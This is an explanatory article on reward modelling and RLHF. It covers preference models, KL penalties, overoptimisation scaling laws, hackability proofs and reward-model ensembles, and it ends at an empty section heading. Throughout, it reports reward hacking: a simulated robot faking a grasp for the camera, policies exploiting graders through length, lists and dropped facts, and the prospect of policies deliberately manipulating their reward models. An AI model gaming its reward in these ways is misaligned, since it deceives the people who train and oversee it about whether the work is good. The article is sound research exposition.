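# Scalable reward modelling and the trustworthiness of AI graders

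## How a reward is learned from judgements

Reward modelling trains an AI system on evaluations of its output. People judge a sample of the output, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and its predictions serve as the training signal, in quantities that no team of people could supply by hand. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed it as a research direction for tasks such as answering emails or running a business, which, unlike board games, have no built-in score and whose objective depends on the intentions of the person who wants the work done. The method became widely known through ChatGPT as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers have since handed much of the judging to language models.

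### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response to a given prompt. The model in training is called a *policy* when it is treated as a probability distribution over responses. Training shifts probability from some responses to others.

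The policy does not start from nothing. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, compares two models on the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only learned to continue text from the internet, supplied George W. Bush and ran on through the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. Part of that further training is imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers that someone else wrote. The rest is a loop:

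1. Draw a prompt from a collection.
2. Sample one or more responses from the policy.
3. Have a grader score each response.
4. Adjust the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become likelier and low-scoring ones less likely, and begin again.

The fourth step takes the direction in parameter space that would make the sampled response more probable and multiplies it by a number for how good the response was relative to some baseline. A positive number moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The grader usually gives a single score to the whole response, so the signal doesn't show which sentence was responsible for it. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 set the pattern that others followed, with roughly 10,000 examples for imitation, comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts for training the grader, and 31,000 prompts for the loop itself.

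Reward modelling can work even if nobody involved knows how to do the task, as long as someone can recognise when it has gone well. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, and the case for reward modelling rests on this assumption. They acknowledge that checking a bare yes-or-no answer can take as much work as finding it, but argue that evaluation is again easier when the user also asks for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. Much of the later difficulty with AI graders comes from tasks where the assumption is doubtful.

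### Checkable and fuzzy tasks

For some tasks, the third step needs no learned grader. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run generated code against a set of tests, and so check thousands of responses without a person reading any of them. Training on such signals is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) links the recent progress of reasoning models in mathematics and programming to this automatic checking. It contrasts these fields with creative writing, open-ended questions and complex work by AI agents, where several outcomes may be valid and their quality depends on context or on consequences that appear much later.

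*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) uses the term *fuzzy tasks* for tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as judging what a research result implies. The systematic flaws do more harm than the lack of clear criteria. Random errors would tend to cancel out over many judgements, but a systematic error appears in the data as a consistent preference, so a model that learns from the data also learns the error.

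"Hard to verify" is a looser label, and *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a LessWrong post, objects that it lumps together tasks with little in common. A commenter singled out the tasks that are merely expensive to verify and expected AI to automate them much sooner than the others. The distinction is worth keeping because more money can buy more results from costly month-long experiments, but no amount can buy a decisive test of whether an argument about future AI systems is sound.

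### From comparisons to scores

Where no program can check the answer, developers collect judgements, and most often they ask for comparisons: which of these two responses to the same prompt is better? The loop needs a number for each response, though, so something has to turn comparisons into scores. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It supposes that each response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

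P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 1 point more than B, then exp(−1) is about 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The *reward model* that produces these scores is usually itself a language model. Developers take one that already follows instructions and add a small output layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. They then train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. Suppose the model scores A one point above B. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores nearly three times as strongly in the other direction.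 Lambert notes that developers commonly go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting (learning the particular examples but little that carries over to new ones).

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing and a reward of 7 has no meaning alone. Since the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the data also don't determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. The model puts every response on a single scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 88% of the time, even if raters comparing A with C would have produced a different result. It also averages the preferences of raters who want different things into a single score. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair as long as the score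 is read as an estimate of how likely the raters are to prefer a response. If they reliably prefer a confident mistake to a hesitant but correct answer, a perfectly fitted reward model will score the mistake higher.

Training also discards the strength of a preference, because a narrow choice and an overwhelming one enter the loss in the same way. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin term to the loss to reflect how much better the chosen response was, but it dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

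### Keeping the policy near its starting point

A reward model learns from a limited range of text, and its scores become unpredictable on text unlike its training data. Lambert gives the mundane case of responses cut off at a length limit. The loop, left to itself, moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including text of a kind that no rater ever saw. The usual precaution is to charge the policy for the distance it travels. The measure of distance is the *KL divergence*: sample responses from the trained policy, take for each the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy minus the logarithm of its probability under the starting policy, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The loop then maximises

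expected reward − β × KL divergence

in which β sets the price of moving.

If a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the starting policy produces them equally often, then a policy that produces A 73% of the time has moved 0.11 nats, and one that always produces A has moved 0.69. A policy that always produces a response the starting policy gave once in a thousand samples has moved 6.9 nats. The measure is therefore largest when a policy favours text that the starting policy would hardly ever have written.

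Lambert derives the exact policy that maximises the penalised objective. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose again that A scores one point above B, and that both start out equally likely. With β at 1, the policy chooses A over B 73% of the time, the same share of comparisons that A wins in the Bradley-Terry model. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of A are about 22,000 to 1, so B almost never appears even though it wins more than a quarter of comparisons. Optimisation can amplify a mild error in the reward model in the same way. The penalty limits this amplification, but it contains no information about which changes to the policy are improvements.

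### Rewarding a response relative to its siblings

The loop also needs the baseline mentioned earlier, against which a score counts as good or bad. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), commonly trains a further network to estimate the reward to expect, and Yang and colleagues point out that this network is often about as large as the policy itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now widely used for reasoning models, does without it. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response receives an *advantage*:

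advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one of four attempts at a mathematics problem is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four fail, their rewards are equal and the prompt provides no training signal about the task. Subtracting the mean also removes the arbitrary constant in a learned reward, which makes GRPO well suited to Bradley-Terry scores.

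Dividing by the standard deviation is more questionable. Two responses with rewards of 7.00 and 7.02 receive advantages of −1 and +1, and so do two responses with rewards of 2 and 8. With a learned grader, the gap of 0.02 may be pure noise, yet it affects the policy as strongly as the gap of 6. Lambert discusses a proposal by Liu and colleagues (2025) to drop the division because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. He also reports the objection that a lone success on a hard problem may deserve that extra weight.

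### Graders that write reasons

The reward model described so far takes a response and returns a number. A *grader* is any model that scores or compares responses, and many graders are ordinary language models following written instructions. The prompt used with MT-Bench, an evaluation of chatbots, contains instructions to compare two responses, explain the comparison briefly and finish with a verdict for one of them or a tie. It also contains an instruction to ignore the order and length of the responses, which suggests that graders don't reliably do so unprompted.

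Changing what a scalar reward model rewards requires collecting new comparisons and retraining it, whereas a developer can change a generative grader's written instructions in a minute, or supply a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, for each prompt. People can also inspect the grader's written explanation, but a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the verdict followed from it. Lambert reports that generative graders, including some trained specially for judging, have tended to score lower than conventional reward models on benchmarks built to test reward models.

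### Proxy and gold

The score a policy trains on, whichever grader supplies it, is a *proxy reward*. It stands in for a better measure of quality, the *gold reward*, which is too slow or expensive to use at every step. In experiments, a stronger model or an expert often supplies the gold reward. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise the gold reward. OpenAI described an early case in 2017, in which people judged a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people judged sincerely, but their judgements were only a proxy for whether the robot had grasped the object. With enough optimisation, the gold reward may start to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

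The main error to measure in a grader that accepts or rejects responses is its *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong or deficient responses that it accepts. Even a low rate can spoil the training signal on difficult tasks. Suppose a grader accepts every correct response and 5% of wrong ones. If the policy is right 10% of the time, 31% of the accepted responses are wrong. If it is right 1% of the time, 83% are wrong. Training reinforces all accepted responses equally, so a grader that looks dependable on easy tasks may reinforce mostly mistakes on tasks at the edge of the policy's ability, where developers most want the policy to learn.

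### Studying weak supervision where the answer is known

None of this could be measured on tasks that nobody can judge, because there would be no gold reward. Researchers therefore choose tasks that some people can judge and keep those people out of the training. Cotra proposed this design, known as *sandwiching*, in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues took it up in 2022. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a non-expert who supervises a capable model using the technique being tested, and an expert who took no part in the work and evaluates the result. Researchers measure the technique by the gap between the model's performance under the non-expert and its performance under expert supervision. In one version, the model answers questions about a research paper that it can read in full, while its supervisors see only the abstract. People who have read the whole paper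 then check the answers.

A related experiment replaces the weak human with a weak model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure of Burns and colleagues (2023), who trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new data, errors included, and trained a large model on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct labels, to find its ceiling. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

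PGR = (strong model under weak supervision − weak supervisor) / (strong model's ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it matched the ceiling. The ratio needs careful interpretation when the supervisor scores almost as high as the ceiling, because a difference of one percentage point can then change it a lot.

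Both designs depend on someone having the right answer to check against. Applying their results to work that no expert can judge is an extrapolation. Proposals to go further, such as recursive reward modelling, in which models trained earlier help people evaluate later ones, deliberately take this step. Whether it is safe depends on whether the training signal stays reliable as the policy improves and finds responses unlike any the grader learned from, and on whether people can trust an AI grader to supply that signal when it may make the same mistakes as the model it grades.

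## What happens when a model is optimised against an imperfect reward

Training a policy against a reward model makes the highest-scoring responses more likely. If the reward model makes errors, some of those responses score highly because they are good and others because they are overrated, and stronger optimisation favours both kinds. A reward model can therefore closely match people's judgements of ordinary responses and still train a policy to produce overrated ones.

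### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent random error, and both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that if a response's proxy score lies some distance above the average, its expected gold reward lies above the average by only a fraction of that distance. The fraction is

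variance of the gold reward / (variance of the gold reward + variance of the error)

If the gold reward and the error have equal variances, half of any apparent gain is error. For example, if each has a standard deviation of 1 and we keep the response with the highest proxy score out of 100 samples, its proxy score is on average 3.5 above the mean, but its gold reward is only 1.8 above. Choosing by gold reward would have gained 2.5. The errors average zero over all responses but are positive on average among the selected ones, because a large positive error makes a response more likely to be selected.

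This kind of noise wastes effort but doesn't lower the gold reward, because the fraction is constant and every rise in the proxy reward still brings some rise in the gold reward. The gold reward can fall only if the errors behave differently, for instance by growing as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score length itself and will keep rewarding it past the point where extra length helps.

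### A large reward model in the role of the human

Measuring such a fall takes far more gold judgements than people can supply without it becoming too expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores, scaling the gold score so that the starting policy averaged 0 and one unit was one standard deviation.

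The experiments used two optimisation methods. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. Reinforcement learning, here PPO without a KL penalty, updates the parameters. With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

To put the methods on one axis, the researchers used the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n they calculated it as

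KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) contains a proof that this is an upper bound, not always the exact value. If a prompt has only two possible responses and both are equally likely, the true divergence can never exceed 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is accurate when two samples are almost never identical, as with most long responses.

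Gao and colleagues wrote their fits in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a sets the early gain and b sets how fast it erodes. Both depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.1, round numbers chosen for the arithmetic, the gold reward is 0.9 at d = 1 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, a divergence of 25 nats. At d = 10 the gain is gone, and beyond that the policy does worse than before optimisation. In general the peak lies at d = a/2b and has a height of a²/4b. (One caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but that is its position.) Reaching 25 nats through best-of-n would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. At 60,000 samples, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, this hypothetical policy would have reached 2.2 and still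 be improving.

In the reinforcement learning fit, the gain vanishes at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, compared with exactly twice for best-of-n. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at about 1.4 when the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is 7.4 nats, and returns to zero at 55 nats. The formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the researchers chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. The best-of-n formula has stronger support because they settled on it after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which are the only scores a developer normally sees.

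The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. One example prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold reward is itself the output of an imperfect model, so the experiment measures how far small reward models depart from a large one. Gao and colleagues say its main limitation is that it omits the further gap between the labels and what people actually want.

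### The effects of model size and data

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, larger reward models produced higher gold rewards. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, one value of the coefficient a fitted all the reward models and only b shrank with size, so a larger reward model delayed the decline but didn't speed up the initial gain. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in a mainly to selection on noise, and b to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar text. On that reading, their larger reward models were more robust to optimisation.

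More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Collecting more comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.686, four passes over the same data to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 comparisons to 0.655.

The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. They optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also similar.

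These distances are not comparable between optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain, and a policy can change in ways that add to the divergence without affecting either reward. The two methods looked more alike when the gold reward was plotted against the proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. In a separate set of runs, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward obtained at a given distance but did not measurably raise the gold reward, on which it had the same effect as stopping early. This is evidence against the idea that the penalty steers a policy towards better responses rather than only limiting how much it changes, though Gao and colleagues caution that the finding may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

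### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one by asking what is the largest gain any method could get from M comparisons if the policy can move at most K nats from its starting point.

Their model is deliberately simple. There is a large stock of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a suitable candidate with probability p. The starting policy picks a candidate without any information about rewards, so on average it gets the mean. The trained policy picks after the comparisons have come in. Its expected gain over the mean is then at most

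σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit, and the proof handles them separately.

Shifting a Gaussian distribution up by s standard deviations produces a KL divergence of s²/2 nats from the original, and no other way of raising its mean by that amount produces less. A KL budget of K nats therefore allows the mean to rise by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues prove this by showing that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t, then choosing the t that minimises this expression. The result explains why Gao's curves initially rise in proportion to the square root of KL.

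M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. In this model, they carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. At most about 2pM of the compared responses will suit a given prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. The expected maximum of N Gaussian draws is at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, so the policy's expected gain grows extremely slowly with the number of comparisons.

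If every response suits every prompt (p = 1), the data limit is about 3.9σ with 1,000 comparisons and about 5.4σ with 1,000,000, so a thousand times as many labels raise the limit by less than 40%. The KL budget that matches the data rises from 7.6 to 14.5 nats. If only one response in a hundred suits a given prompt, the two limits are 2.5σ and 4.5σ. In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the information unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

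Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get fairly close to the ceiling. Their construction takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair to get the full ranking. A million comparisons are enough to rank 1,414 responses, and the best of 1,414 Gaussian draws is on average about 3.3σ above the mean. That is well below the ceiling of 5.4σ, but the gap between the two bounds narrows to a factor of about √2 as the budgets grow. Noisy labels don't change the ceiling, but the construction then ranks each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins, and needs more comparisons for the errors to average out.

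In the experimental test, the researchers used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. They collected 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt, then varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. To evaluate each proxy, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with many values of n, and recorded the highest gold reward achieved at any n.

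For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √(log M) fit explained 98.9% of the variation for the 1.7-billion proxy and 97.2% for the 4-billion one. It also remained good when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the samples that imitates KL-penalised training, and when they added noise that flipped about a third of the labels.

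The evidence for very slow growth is strong, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because log M and √(log M) have almost the same shape over the range tested. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with clean labels, but log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. Each fit had a free intercept and slope, so the experiment tested the shape of the relationship but not the height of the ceiling.

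### A ceiling and a curve

Gao's curve falls after its peak, whereas the bound of Aouad and colleagues levels off. The two are compatible because the bound covers every possible use of the comparisons, including the best one. The proof that the bound is nearly attainable uses a proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward given all the data. A policy that raises the average score under this proxy raises the average gold reward by the same amount, so optimising too far stops improving the gold reward but does not reduce it.

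An ordinary reward model has no such guarantee. It also scores responses that its data barely cover, sometimes very highly, and optimisation moves the policy towards the ones it overrates. Gao's curve shows how much a policy gains or loses by optimising against one particular reward model, at each distance from the initial policy. Aouad and colleagues keep only the highest point of each such curve in their experiment. They could find that point because they had the gold reward, but a developer without it may train past the peak.

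The theory also makes assumptions that real systems violate. One is that gold rewards are Gaussian, although the upper bound needs only that very high rewards be no more common than under a Gaussian distribution, and in the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues inspected, the gold scores were skewed towards low values. The assumption that rewards are independent is less realistic. Under that assumption, a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas a useful reward model generalises to new text. All the test prompts in the experiment were new, so every measured gain came from generalisation, which the theory represents only through the number p. The figures of 3.9σ and 5.4σ are therefore best taken as illustrations of how slowly gains grow with more data, not as limits on any actual system.

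### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Everything so far assumes that enormous errors in the proxy are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are more common. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a standard example. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can obtain an arbitrarily high proxy reward without becoming more useful, even while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point in KL.

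If the error in the proxy exceeds x with probability 1/x³, the starting policy produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that produces such an error in 1% of responses, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average proxy reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.15 nats. A policy that produces an error above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 responses gains at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Almost all of its output is unchanged, so its gold reward barely changes and the KL penalty is tiny. If the error were Gaussian, an error of 1,000 standard deviations would be so improbable that producing one in 1% of responses would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

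Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty lets the optimal policy achieve an arbitrarily high gold reward. To see which case applies to real reward models, they scored random text and ordinary model output with two open reward models. The distributions looked approximately normal, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Both tests suggest that these reward models had light tails, though each covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

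Yet Gao's gold rewards still fell. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails because the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. To show how much independence matters, they give an example in which the gold reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for responses more than 1 above or below the mean, but its error has a standard deviation of 2 for the mediocre responses in between. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, a proxy score above 6 comes from a mediocre response roughly a million times as often as from a response whose gold reward is that high. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore yields responses whose gold reward is at most about 1.

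The theorem on heavy tails shows that bad policies with high reward and low KL exist, not that training will find them. A developer can rule them out by capping the reward, but this introduces an error where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, an agent that trades shares on a capped reward has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF has succeeded so far.

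### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

A proxy that simplifies the gold reward without ever contradicting it might avoid these problems. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises this idea by calling a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected gold reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. Rewarding only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because it then scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together.

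The harmless case depends on the robot having a short list of fixed behaviours, but a language model's probabilities can vary continuously. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the gold reward does or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

Even a proxy that ranks every response correctly can fail the test. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with gold rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A policy that gives the best response 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time has an expected gold reward of 1.2 and an expected proxy reward of 0.8. A policy that always gives the middle response scores 1 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward. The proof generalises this example using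 the fact that expected rewards are linear in how often a policy takes each action. Unless two linear functions agree on every ranking, there is some direction in which one rises and the other falls. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not remove the problem.

In this example, a policy that fully maximises the proxy always gives the best response, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. A proxy fails the test if it misorders a single pair of policies, even if training would never move from one to the other. Nontrivial unhackable proxies do exist for any finite set of policies that differ in their behaviour. Skalse and colleagues advise using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the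 result before deployment.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimisation pushes the true reward below that policy's level. In the worked example of Gao's curve, overoptimisation begins at d = 5, where the gold reward starts to fall, but hacking in this sense begins only at d = 10. The difference matters for monitoring because a policy can lose most of its gain in true reward and still look better than the starting policy.

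### More capable policies

None of these laws contains a term for the policy's ability. The bound of Aouad and colleagues limits the gain over the starting policy, so a better starting policy keeps its advantage. They measured that gain by selecting among samples, without training a policy. Gao and colleagues compared policies of only two sizes. Their finding is evidence against the view that a larger policy must exploit a given reward model sooner, but it is weak support for extrapolating to models far beyond 6 billion parameters.

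Other comparisons give mixed results. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reviews reports that more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than weaker ones. He also cites a finding that a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion one when trained directly on preferences. He notes that most such comparisons cover two to five sizes within one model family. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked their rewards less, particularly when the reward was better designed, but the lowest hacking rate, at 32 billion parameters, was still 11.9%.

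In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using language models as graders and a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. When graders gave only a verdict, making the grader larger than the policy still improved the policy's gold ratings. When graders wrote out their reasoning first, the ratings usually peaked lower and could fall steeply afterwards. On the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings as in chess, one 4-billion-parameter policy trained with such a grader reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the main run.

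Gao and colleagues warn that their scaling laws may break down for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the policies they studied were too weak to do. Limiting the KL divergence from the starting policy offers limited protection against this, because the divergence needed depends on what the starting policy already does. If a weak model writes a persuasive but false argument once in a million responses, training it to do so every time requires a divergence of 13.8 nats. If a stronger model already writes one in every hundred responses, the same change requires only 4.6 nats.

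## Making a reward model harder to exploit

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can move towards overrated responses, but it does not correct the reward model's errors. Researchers have tried to deal with those errors by combining several reward models, lowering scores that look uncertain, training the reward model on responses it had overrated, and collecting new judgements while the policy trains.

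### Combining several reward models

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons make somewhat different errors, because each starts from different random values and sees the data in a different order. An *ensemble* scores every response with several such models and combines the scores. In the earlier Gaussian example with equal variances, averaging five proxies with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth, so the real part of the gain rises from 50% to 83%. But if half of each proxy's error variance comes from a mistake all five share, the real part rises only to 62.5%, and adding more proxies with the same shared mistake cannot raise it above 67%.

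Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao's experiment with open models, using a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold reward model of 7 billion. They trained five proxies on identical data and varied only the random seed. In some runs they also flipped a quarter of the labels, to imitate how often human raters disagree. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

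- mean: the average of the five scores
- worst case: the lowest of the five scores
- uncertainty-weighted: the average − λ × the variance of the five scores

Suppose response A scores 1 with every proxy, while response B scores 4 with one proxy and 0.5 with the other four. B has the higher mean, 1.2, so a policy trained on the mean can still raise its reward by exploiting a single proxy. A scores higher under both the worst-case rule (1 to 0.5) and the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5 (1 to 0.22).

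In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxy reward models raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single proxy with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. Averaging the proxies' scores still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy, but the two pessimistic rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large to stop it, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. Four proxies worked about as well as five. Ensembles still helped when each proxy was nearly as large as the policy, so their benefit adds to that of a larger reward model.

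### Errors that every member shares

Within each of Coste's ensembles, all the proxy reward models started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, investigated how much this limits their diversity. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times for each task. For a given size and task, the 25 resulting reward models had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data. But in summarisation and dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of the same 16 responses was best.

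The Bradley-Terry model determines scores only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so the lowest of five scores may come from the reward model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

In one task, summarising Reddit posts, best-of-n selection with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy on 85.3% of prompts, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble of reward models built on one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble built on five separate runs raised it to 90%. Separate pretraining also made overoptimisation rarer in reinforcement learning, but few developers would pay to pretrain a large model several times.

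Even these more diverse ensembles failed to prevent several hacks. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data, but about half of the policy's responses after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which leaves fewer claims to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so taking the mean, median or minimum of their scores made little difference.

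Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles are informative about borderline responses, where members tend to disagree, but less informative far from the training data, where members may all extrapolate in the same direction. For instance, the preferred summaries in the training data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and all members extended this pattern to lengths the data never covered.

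The two studies therefore differ on whether ensembles solve the problem. Coste's study took its correct labels from a reward model and flipped some at random, which favours no particular feature. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for dialogue and summary quality and inspected what the policies wrote, so their more negative conclusion is probably the better guide to practice. They also found more reward hacking when they used a language model that had never seen the preference data as the evaluator than when they used one trained on the same data as the proxies.

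### Pessimism about uncertain scores

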